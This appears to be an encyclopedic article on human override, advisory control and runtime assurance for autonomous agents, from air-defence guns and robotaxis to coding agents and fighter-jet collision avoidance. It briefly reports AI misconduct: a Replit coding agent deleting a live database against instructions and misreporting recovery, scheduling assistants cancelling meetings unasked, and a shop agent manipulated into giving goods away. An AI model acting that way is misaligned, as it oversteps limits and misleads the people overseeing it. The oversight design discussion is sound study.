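# Human override and advisory control of autonomous AI agents in hostile or high-risk conditions

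## What override and advice are, and who does what

An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Human override means that a person replaces one of the agent's decisions with their own. Advisory control is looser, with people advising the agent, or the person in charge of it, during the work. Designers use these arrangements when a machine has to act faster or farther away than a person can manage, but nobody wants it to act entirely alone.

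The Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), a gun the United States first deployed at its forward bases in Iraq in 2005, is a simple example. It detects an incoming rocket or shell and fires 20mm rounds to destroy it in the air. A soldier can call off the shot but has very little time to do so. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, cites the military writer Peter W. Singer, who puts the time at half a second and adds that few soldiers will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. According to an Army publication, however, the soldier's role is to certify the target before the gun fires.

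### Agent, operator and adviser

In this example, the gun system is the agent and the soldier is the operator, the person with authority to override it. An adviser counsels the operator or the agent but cannot impose a decision on either.

Job titles are a poor guide to these roles. The US Department of Defense uses "operator" more broadly, for a person who operates a platform or weapon system, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes in a review of American policy. The robotaxi company Waymo calls its remote human staff "agents", although by its own account they only give advice. Disagreements between the person and the machine are a better guide. The person is an operator if their choice prevails, and an adviser if the machine or somebody else may set it aside. One person can hold both roles at different times in the same shift, in which case the arrangement should make clear which role applies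 when.

The agent's own authority is usually conditional, meaning it lasts only while stated conditions are met. For example, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons in the United States, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The time and area limits are the conditions, and reaching one of them is the trigger, the observed event at which authority passes from the agent. Ending the engagement puts the weapon into a fallback state, which an agent enters when it may not continue and no human has decided what it should do.

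### Forms of override

A veto blocks an action without replacing it. If a soldier calls off one C-RAM shot, the gun can still engage the next rocket. A correction changes the action and leaves the agent running, as when an operator moves a point on a survey robot's route. In a takeover, the person does the work directly, for example by steering from a video feed. A stop ends the agent's activity and puts it in its fallback state.

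These forms of override require different things of the operator. To veto a proposed action, the operator only has to see that it is wrong. Correcting it requires a better idea, and taking over requires skill, a working link and enough understanding of the situation to continue partway through. Stopping the machine is easiest for the operator, but whether it is safe depends on where the machine is. For example, a delivery robot that halts is a danger on a level crossing but only a nuisance on a pavement.

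European law covers most of these forms. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight, in the text as at 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- decide against using the system in a particular situation;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
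- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Part of this list fits a system that makes recommendations better than it fits an agent. A clerk can disregard a recommendation, but not an action an agent has already taken, and many actions cannot be reversed. Human control of an agent therefore depends mostly on being able to intervene or stop it.

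### Directions of advice

The most familiar kind of adviser speaks to the operator, who is the only one dealing with the machine. *Robot as Partner*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, mentions a wearable computer with a camera that lets experts in an office see what a technician in the field sees. An expert who watches a robot's camera picture and advises its operator is in the same position. The agent needs no information about the adviser. Advice takes longer to have an effect this way because it has to pass through the operator first.

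Advice can also go straight to an agent that keeps the final decision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance in which the car sends a request for information and a staff member replies with advice that the driving system can use or reject. The staff do not monitor the cars continuously, which would hardly be possible with about 70 of them on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. In an earlier account, Waymo (2024) compared the exchange to phoning a friend. The car keeps using its own information while it waits, because the road may change before the answer arrives, and it continues to do so afterwards.

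In *Collaborative Control* (1999), Fong, Thorpe and Baur proposed that a remotely operated robot should treat the human as an imprecise and limited source of information, much like any other noisy component. Their later paper describes a robot whose range sensors give conflicting readings about an obstacle ahead. On its own, the robot can wait, possibly forever, make a detour that uses up resources, or drive on and risk damage. With collaborative control, it can instead send a camera image to a person, who may see at once that driving on is acceptable. The robot can weigh the reply against other evidence, using its record of that person's expertise and accuracy. Each question also has an expiry time, and if no one answers, the robot may raise its own level of autonomy. When Fong and colleagues studied people using the system, they found that different users could answer the same question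 quite differently and that users grew tired of answering, both of which support treating replies as fallible.

In the remaining pattern, delegation, the agent chooses to let an adviser decide its next action. One message in the same system works this way. The robot detects motion, sends an image, asks whether it shows an intruder, and says it will follow the person if the answer is yes. The human's reply decides only whether the robot follows the person, and the robot makes every other decision.

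Delegation and advice are easy to confuse. A car is taking advice if it can reject a reply from remote staff and can also proceed without one, but if it must wait at a junction until somebody confirms that the way is clear, it has delegated that decision, whatever the staff are called. This is one reason to be cautious when a company describes its own service as "advice". Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that we should establish whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. That seems right, though the labels still matter for the narrower purpose of finding out, after an accident, whose decision went wrong.

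### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons sort these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. In the definitions Human Rights Watch uses, a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

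If an operator hesitates or loses contact, the weapon cannot fire when the operator is in the loop, but it can when the operator is on the loop. The two accounts of the C-RAM differ on this point, since a soldier who certifies targets is in the loop and a soldier with a veto is on it. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Deciding whether this is the case requires judging the operator's real chance of intervening, not just checking that an override button exists.

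The Pentagon uses other terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the official category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Under the official definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation is autonomous even if an operator can override it. The Pentagon would therefore class a well-supervised gun as autonomous, although Human Rights Watch would not call it "fully autonomous". The American terms may change, since a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days.

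The hardware does not determine the category either. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot could not fire without a human command when Human Rights Watch described it, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Moving a person from "in" to "on" the loop may take only a change of settings or orders. Finer scales grade autonomy by level, but they too describe how people use a system as much as what it can do.

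### Supervisory control

Engineers call much of this supervisory control. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* compares it to a human supervisor directing and monitoring a subordinate. The person sends goals, constraints, plans and orders. The machine carries out the task with its own sensing and intelligence, and reports what it has accomplished and where it has had difficulty. Fong and colleagues point out that a robot in trouble under this scheme can only carry on badly or stop, and that failure follows if the human does not recognise that the robot is ill-suited to the situation. This is hard to recognise when the robot's behaviour does not reveal its beliefs and plans.

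The idea comes from work on remotely operated machines. In about 1945 Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed mechanical arms that let an operator outside a sealed "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside it. Electrical and hydraulic drives and closed-circuit television then let the operator work from any distance, but greater distance meant longer delays. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly a delay affects remote control, and operators of the lunar machine Surveyor met the problem on a real mission. An operator could make a small move, wait for the result and move again, but this was slow. Ferrell and Sheridan showed in 1967 that supervisory control could avoid this problem, because the machine handled the fast reactions itself. They found that it also helped when there was no delay, in tasks where the machine had to react faster than a distant person could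 to avoid colliding with something or dropping an object. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) extended the analysis to underwater vehicles and examined how the operator's control depends on the degree of automation.

### High-risk and hostile conditions

Conditions are high-risk when a mistake can do irreversible harm and there is little time to prevent it, as in air defence. The AI Act uses "high-risk" differently, for a legal class of systems. Israel's Iron Dome sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide immediately whether to fire for an interception to work. Germany's Mantis system can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. Doing nothing lets the rocket through, but firing cannot be undone, and even a successful interception can scatter shrapnel over civilians. Because neither choice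 is a safe default, the operator cannot simply wait until the facts are clear.

In hostile conditions, an adversary interferes with the agent's sensing, its communication or the people involved. The directive, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure, alongside human error and software faults. Decoys corrupt what the agent senses, and jamming cuts its link to the operator. An adversary can also impersonate an adviser or raise false alarms until the operator stops responding to them.

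A deliberate opponent is harder to plan for than a fault because the opponent can learn the rules. A robot that raises its own autonomy when nobody answers its question may be acting sensibly if the user is distracted, but an adversary can trigger the same response by jamming the link and so control how much authority the robot has. Anyone who can forge a stop command can also abuse the override channel to disable the agent. The Department of Defense accordingly requires testing against adaptive adversaries, and anti-tamper mechanisms in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could do. Jamming also gives armies a reason to field weapons that need no link. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, can operate where radio control is unavailable, so a remote operator cannot override it there.

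### Four kinds of failure

An arrangement of this kind can fail in four ways, and ordinary machines provide an example of each.

- **No override when one was needed.** A driver reads a message while the car's lane-keeping system follows old road markings into a construction site.
- **An override that made things worse.** A driver brakes hard, feels the anti-lock system shake the pedal, takes this for a fault and lifts off. The car needs more road to stop.
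- **An override that came too late.** An account holder cancels an automatic payment the morning after the bank has sent the money.
- **An override that did not take effect.** An office worker presses "cancel" on a printer, and it carries on through the pages already in its memory.

Reducing one kind of override failure can increase another. A missing override often reflects inattention or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Louder warnings and more encouragement to intervene will reduce missing overrides, but they will also produce more harmful ones, such as drivers lifting off the brake. Correcting late overrides raises the same difficulty, because acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence. Harmful overrides are also the hardest to count, since nobody sees what the agent would have done once a person has intervened.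 Better operator judgment will not fix an override that fails to take effect, and the fault may stay hidden until somebody tests the control under working conditions.

If a vehicle runs on for three seconds after the operator presses the stop button and hits something, investigators can easily mistake a late press for a slow command, or the reverse. To tell them apart, they need a record of when the operator acted, when the signal reached the machine and when the machine responded. Reconstructing the event afterwards is no substitute for this record when authority moves back and forth during a task, because control that varies with time and situation makes a failure hard to reproduce, as Fong and colleagues warned of their own system.

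## Deciding what the agent may do alone

An agent's designers have to decide which actions it may take without asking. They can list the actions and consider how bad an error in each would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much time there is to decide. The answers determine which of three rules applies: the agent may act, must ask first, or must stop.

Take an invented robot that a fire service sends into a damaged chemical plant:

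| Action | Worst likely error | Reversible? | Time to decide | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive down a corridor and photograph gauges | A wasted trip | Yes | Plenty | Act |
| Close a valve on a fast leak | A halted production line | Yes, at a cost | Seconds | Act, then report |
| Vent a tank into the open air | Toxic gas over nearby houses | No | Several minutes | Ask first |
| Enter a room where the gas is close to exploding | An explosion | No | None once inside | Stop at the door |

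The same action can require different rules in different situations. If a tank were seconds from bursting, no operator could answer in time, so the designers would have to choose in advance between a toxic release and an explosion.

They should also establish in advance which actions are reversible, because the agent may get this wrong. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting what it could change. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites the case and treats permissions and separate working environments as the first line of defence. These controls can prevent an agent from deleting a database even if it ignores its instructions.

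The list is harder to write for agents built on large language models, because they can put together actions that nobody anticipated. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a "behavioral envelope", a written specification of what an application may do, including checkpoints where work pauses until a human gives permission or other input. Software outside the agent enforces the limits, so they don't rely on the agent to limit itself. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of the main mechanisms, but someone still has to set the limits.

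### The price of acting, asking and stopping

Rough costs make these judgments easier to compare. Suppose the robot finds a slow leak and proposes to close a valve. There is a 2% chance that it has picked the wrong valve, and closing the wrong one would cost 1,000. A human who checks the choice catches 90% of errors. Stopping and leaving the leak to a repair crew costs 10.

- Acting alone costs 2% of 1,000, or 20 on average.
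- Asking costs 2 on average, because one error in ten still gets through, plus the cost of the delay.
- Stopping costs 10.

Asking is therefore best when the loss from delay is below 8, and stopping is best when it is above 8. Acting alone is never the best choice here.

Now suppose the leak is faster and stopping leads to a loss of 40. Asking is best until the loss from the delay reaches 18. Beyond that point the robot should close the valve itself. It is no more likely to be right than before, but stopping would lead to twice as much loss as acting.

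Stopping is itself a decision, and designers can easily overlook the harm it can do, which depends on what happens while the machine stands still. "When in doubt, stop" is a good rule for the slow leak if the operator is slow to answer, but a bad one for the fast leak.

In general, let *p* be the probability of an error, *L* the loss it causes, *c* the share of errors a human check catches, *d* the loss from delay and *s* the loss from stopping. The expected loss is *pL* if the agent acts, (1 − *c*)*pL* + *d* if it asks, and *s* if it stops. The check reduces the expected loss from errors by *cpL*, or 18 in the example. If a tired reviewer catches only half the errors, the expected loss from asking is 10 before any delay, which is no better than stopping in the slow-leak case. The calculation leaves out the reviewer's time and the correct actions that a reviewer wrongly blocks, both of which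 add to the loss from asking. It also assumes that the agent will accept the reviewer's answer. Researchers use a model called the off-switch game to study whether it will.

Average results are a reasonable guide for valves that the robot closes every week, but a poor one for actions that could destroy the plant, because no later successes could offset the loss. Designers can require human approval for those actions regardless of the average.

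### Levels of automation

An older way to divide work between people and machines is to assign a level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report introduced a ten-level scale. In the version now in common use, it runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels matter most for override. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7, it acts and then tells the human. The C-RAM gun would be at level 5 or 6, depending on which account of the soldier's role is correct.

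A single autonomy level can't fully describe a machine that does one part of a job alone but needs help with another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore applies levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The plant robot could collect gas readings by itself but still need approval to vent a tank.

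The model also gives designers criteria for choosing a level. Designers first consider how the level affects the human's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Effects on the human come first because, according to Parasuraman and colleagues, automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. For example, a valve-closing robot could be so reliable that no operator at the plant remembers how to close the valves when it fails.

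A level leaves much of the design undecided, though. "Level 6", for example, does not specify how long the veto period should last or which actions need one. In a paper summarised in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber of North Carolina State University discusses several conceptual criticisms of levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that levels-of-automation models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions can differ from what researchers observe.

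Fixing the level of automation in advance can also cause problems. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected losses of efficiency, performance and safety to designers who set its type and level once and never change them. In the leaking valve example, the best rule shifted between asking, stopping and acting as the consequences changed, even though the function stayed the same.

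### Adjustable autonomy

Under adjustable autonomy, control passes between the agent and the human during the work, and the hard part is deciding when. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reviews earlier systems that each relied on a single test. Some handed over control when the human's decision had the higher expected value, and others when the agent was uncertain, when an error could cause serious harm, or when the agent lacked the ability to decide. Uncertainty is a poor test by itself, since an agent can be very unsure about something that hardly matters. All these systems also chose once who would decide and kept to that choice, even if the chosen party never made a decision.

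The three researchers encountered this problem in their own office at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where their system, Electric Elves, ran for more than six months. Each user had a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, offer its user as a speaker and order lunch. An early version learned from its user's choices when to decide alone and when to ask. If it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely, which kept colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

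The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but some failures were dramatic. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

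The researchers replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who may decide and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. A sequence can also include an action, written D, that gives the human more time but has drawbacks. Under H(5)DH(5)A, the assistant asks its user, postpones the meeting, asks again and then decides. A plant robot might gain time by slowing a pump.

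To compare strategies, the agent needs four estimates: how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is by a given time, how much waiting costs, and what it would pay and gain by buying time. The expected value of asking until time *T* and then deciding alone is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *P*(no reply by *T*) × [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and *W* is the penalty for waiting. The first term covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the agent's decision if none does.

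In the slow leak example, suppose that each minute of waiting adds a loss of 1, and that there is a 70% chance of a reply within five minutes, arriving after two minutes on average. A reply brings the total loss to 4, with 2 from errors that the human misses and 2 from the wait. If nobody replies, the robot has lost 5 by waiting and must still act, which adds 20, or stop, which adds 10. Asking, then stopping if nobody replies, gives an average loss of 7.3, which is better than the 10 from stopping at once. Asking, then acting if nobody replies, gives 10.3, which is worse. If stopping adds 40 instead, asking and then acting becomes the best plan, at 10.3 against 16.3 for asking and then stopping. Designers should therefore choose the deadline together with what the robot does when it passes.

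In experiments, Scerri and colleagues found that the agent acted more autonomously when the penalty for changing the schedule was very low or very high than when it was moderate. Making it easier to gain time therefore does not always lead the agent to consult people more.

The final version of Friday used a Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions by considering sequences of uncertain outcomes. It made many thousands of decisions about autonomy over several months, and its designers report that these were consistently sensible. However, the worst outcome was a missed meeting, and nobody was trying to defeat the system. The method also depends on estimates of how often people reply, which are of little use if an opponent is jamming the link. Some users wanted firmer guarantees, so the designers let them forbid or require particular actions regardless of the calculation's result.

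### When one error leads to another

An agent's recent mistakes can also affect when a human should take over. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result can make its next diagnosis wrong too. Yan and colleagues use the term "turbulent AI risk" for incidents that make further incidents more likely. They study when a human should take control of an agent that faces this risk and when to return control to it.

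The model has two regimes. In one, a human directs the work with help from the AI, whose mistakes can still enter the project. In the other, a fixed AI policy works alone with a small automatic safeguard. While the human is in charge, the supervisor chooses what to do on the project and how much effort to spend on checking. In either regime, the supervisor also chooses how urgently to switch to the other. The supervisor aims to balance the value of the project against operating costs, checking, instability and a fee for each handover.

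The model uses a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. For a single type of incident, the rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ₖ)

where μ is the rate without any history, the sum runs over the times *t*ₖ of past incidents, and φ is the extra risk each one adds, which fades with time. The full model separates incorrect beliefs about the project from invalid actions, and lets each type make the other more likely. In the simulations, checking reduces φ and leaves μ unchanged, so even the most careful supervisor cannot prevent every incident.

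The paper uses data to test whether past incidents help to predict later ones. The researchers fitted models to logs of coding agents and tested them on 78 further sessions, which contained 52 incidents. They also used 950 runs from a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals and constraints. Incident history improved the predictions in both cases, and the 90% intervals for the improvement excluded zero. But 52 incidents is a small number, and the paper describes the analyses as exploratory and the labels in the coding logs as provisional. Better prediction also doesn't show that one error causes the next, because a difficult stretch of work could cause both. In that case, catching the first error would do less to prevent the second.

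The findings about supervision all come from a simulation. A learning algorithm worked out when to switch, and the researchers scored its policy on the balance of benefits and costs, where higher is better:

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the human in control |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, using the timing of past incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switches, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
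| Never switches | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Approximate benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching control with a record of the timing beat both fixed arrangements and came close to the benchmark. Without that record, a policy that started with the human in control did worse than one that never delegated. Flexible control can therefore be worse than a fixed rule if it relies on poor information.

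The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. In runs that started with the AI in control, the human was in charge 46.4% of the time at the baseline setting. This share fell to 0.9% when past incidents had half as much effect on later ones, and rose to 73.6% when they had one and a half times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. An organisation would need good estimates of both quantities before it relied on such a policy. Higher handover fees made whoever started in control more likely to keep it.

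The model assumes that supervisors see every incident promptly, but in practice an incorrect belief inside an agent can go unnoticed for a long time. Supervisors in the model also control only the rate of switching. For example, at a rate of one switch every ten minutes, there is a 61% chance that no switch has happened after five minutes. Yan and colleagues therefore say that the mechanism is not an emergency stop and that critical incidents may need an immediate override. Neither regime involves stopping work, so the model cannot be used to determine when a pause would be better than either controller.

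For the plant robot, such a model is more relevant to supervising a whole shift than to a single valve. It suggests that an operator should keep checking for a while after a run of errors, even if the work looks normal again. This makes sense if errors lead to further errors and checking interrupts them, but the simulation assumes both.

### Widening authority as the agent proves reliable

A good record over weeks or months may justify changing the rules to let an agent do more alone. Under this approach, called graduated autonomy, the agent begins with narrow authority and gains more as it demonstrates reliability. The idea has gained support among AI developers and safety researchers, partly because nobody can approve every step of an agent that takes thousands of them. People who face too many requests start approving without looking, which makes every check less useful. Dropping the routine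 requests leaves them more attention for the serious ones.

Giving an agent more authority does not have to mean supervising it less. Experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

For the slow leak, a fairly modest record of correct choices would justify letting the robot act alone. Acting alone is better than stopping if the chance of picking the wrong valve is below 1%. About 300 correct choices in a row would give 95% confidence that the chance is that low, provided the choices were independent and future conditions resemble past ones.

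The objection to graduated autonomy is that future conditions may differ from past ones. Suppose one valve closure in a thousand happens in thick smoke. A record of 300 closures then has about a 74% chance of including none in smoke, so the operator can learn almost nothing from it about how the robot would perform there. The record is even weaker evidence if errors cluster, because 300 closures on a few calm days are not 300 independent tests.

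An agent that performs well in one place can also do badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first trial lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into steep discounts. Months later, with improved models and oversight tools, the shop did much better in the company's offices. The same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that new customers may find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. An adversary would also have a reason to delay an attack until the agent had more authority.

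Designers can still use graduated autonomy if they extend an agent's authority only to the actions and conditions that its record covers. A robot that has reliably closed valves in clear air can keep doing so alone there, but should still ask for approval in smoke. Realistic trials in smoke would provide evidence sooner than real emergencies would.

Even this is unlikely to be enough for the most severe actions. If an error would mean a loss of 1,000,000 and stopping still means a loss of 10, acting alone is worthwhile only when the probability of error is below 0.001%. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 300,000 error-free actions. Few operators will collect such a record for venting a tank, so that decision should stay with a human whenever there is time to ask, however well the robot has handled valves.

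## Choosing the conditions that trigger an override

Conditional authority depends on a trigger that detects when the agent should no longer act alone. Designers can choose from six main kinds of trigger, and they often combine several because each misses dangers that another would catch. An adversary can tamper with each kind in a different way.

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | Who can manipulate it |
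|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit crossed | A measured quantity, such as gas concentration, going out of range | Dangers nobody measures, and fast ones that leave no time after the limit | Anyone who can reach the sensor, or who knows the limit and stays just inside it |
| Predicted breach of a limit | A limit the agent is about to cross | Anything the prediction leaves out | Anyone who can corrupt the position data or maps behind the prediction |
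| Agent's reported uncertainty | Doubts that the agent states | Confident mistakes | The agent itself, and anyone who can write text that it reads |
| Unfamiliar input | Conditions unlike those in training or testing | Familiar-looking situations where the usual action is wrong | Anyone who can make a danger look ordinary, or an ordinary scene look strange |
| Disagreement between independent systems | A fault in one of them | Mistakes they share | Anyone who can fool one system to force an alarm, or all of them to prevent one |
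| Operator's judgment | Problems that no designer foresaw | Whatever the operator cannot see, or sees too late | Anyone who controls what reaches the operator, including the agent |

Fixed limits are the easiest to test and explain. The plant robot can stop whenever its gas sensor passes a set reading, and anyone can check afterwards that it did. But the same limit has to work in every situation. An altitude limit that gives a pilot in a gentle descent plenty of time may be far too low for a steep dive, and raising it would set off the alarm throughout an ordinary low-level flight. Predicting the breach avoids this problem by taking speed and direction into account, but the prediction can be wrong.

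A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares what the agent senses now with what it met in training or testing. It could make the plant robot ask for help in smoke even if nobody had written a rule about smoke. But it may also react to harmless changes, such as fresh paint in a corridor, and miss dangers that look normal, such as a valve with the wrong label.

Disagreement between systems is informative only if they fail for different reasons. If two systems each miss 5% of obstacles independently, both will miss the same obstacle only 0.25% of the time. If they share a camera or training data, the figure could be as high as 5%. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicated systems remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, which are common in components that learn. This is a reason to combine different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

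Disagreement between different language models may not be a reliable trigger for an override. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models each predict whether an agent built on the same model would complete a coding task. The three predictions agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. A trigger based on disagreement would have missed most of the failures.

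An operator can notice things that no automatic test covers, such as a colleague who is still in the building. But operators can act only on the information they receive, which may not reveal the agent's mistaken beliefs.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers have a well-developed way to act on a predicted breach, called runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a filter between a machine and a controller that nobody has fully verified. One common form, the Simplex architecture, works as follows:

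1. The primary controller proposes an action. It may be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot, and the design does not assume that its proposals are safe.
2. A monitor checks whether the action would take the machine beyond the point where it could still recover.
3. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, keeps a safe response ready.
4. A switching rule lets the proposed action through if it passes the check, and otherwise gives control to the backup.

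Control has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no safety rule from the smaller set in which the machine can keep obeying the rules. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the smaller set the recovery region and uses its boundary as the switching condition.

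For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the boundary. A robot moving at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a*, after a delay *τ*, can stop within a distance *d* if

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

Suppose the plant robot is two metres from a room full of gas and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. With no delay, it can stop in time at any speed up to 2 metres per second. A delay of half a second lowers the limit to about 1.56 metres per second. The monitor must switch to the backup before the robot exceeds that speed, even though the robot is still outside the room and has broken no rule.

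More complicated machines rarely have such a simple formula, so the monitor simulates the recovery. It predicts where the proposed action would leave the machine a moment later, then simulates the backup taking over from there. It allows the action only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state the machine can safely maintain, such as parked for a ground robot or, for a fixed-wing aircraft that has to keep flying, perhaps circling clear of obstacles. Because the monitor checks for a safe path before allowing each action, the machine always has one to follow when the monitor blocks the next action.

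Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking this way during operation can also relax the need for a simple backup and replace advance proof that the backup is safe. If the backup proposes a bad recovery plan, the machine can follow the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

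The main advantage of runtime assurance is that its safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace the controller with a newer neural network without repeating the proof. For the same reason, it is one of the few triggers that can work when nobody understands the agent's internal state.

The proof depends on how accurately the machine and its surroundings are modelled. If a wet floor halves its braking, the plant robot needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, even with no delay. Engineers can allow for modelling errors by adding a safety margin or simulating a range of possible futures. Both methods make the monitor intervene earlier, and therefore more often when there is no danger.

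Designers also have to decide when the primary controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the check passes, control may switch rapidly between the primary and backup controllers and wear out the machinery. Designers can instead keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval.

The monitor and backup also need protection from attackers. *S3A* (2012) uses Simplex to contain malware in the primary controller and puts the safety controller and switching logic on a separate processor. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to drones. It describes an architecture in which both controllers receive the sensor data, so separating the software would not help if an attacker forged the readings.

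The approach suits movement better than many other kinds of action, because engineers can write down the limits and predict when a vehicle will cross them. It is much harder to predict which edits by a coding agent will cause trouble a week later. A backup also cannot reverse a gas release, so the monitor has to block a dangerous one before it begins.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

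The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies runtime assurance with the usual roles reversed, so that the machine overrides the human. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the human pilot as the primary controller, while conventional software with no machine learning monitors the aircraft and intervenes.

The software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. In *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit writes that recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches that profile. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the ground.

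In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and radioed him three times to recover, but had no way to take the controls. At about the third call, Auto GCAS began to pull the aircraft up. Hobbs and colleagues put the recovery at less than 3,000 feet above the ground, or roughly three seconds from impact at the average rate of descent. The student told Thuloweit that he woke, saw the ground approaching and started to pull up, but the system had already acted.

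A warning alone could not have helped while he was unconscious. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) explains that the traffic collision avoidance system on commercial aircraft alerts the pilot and recommends a manoeuvre. This advisory system relies on a pilot who can respond.

Auto GCAS is designed to act late. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, after an alert pilot would have acted.

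Pilots also have final authority over the system, provided they are able to act. They can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety margin for low-level flying or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

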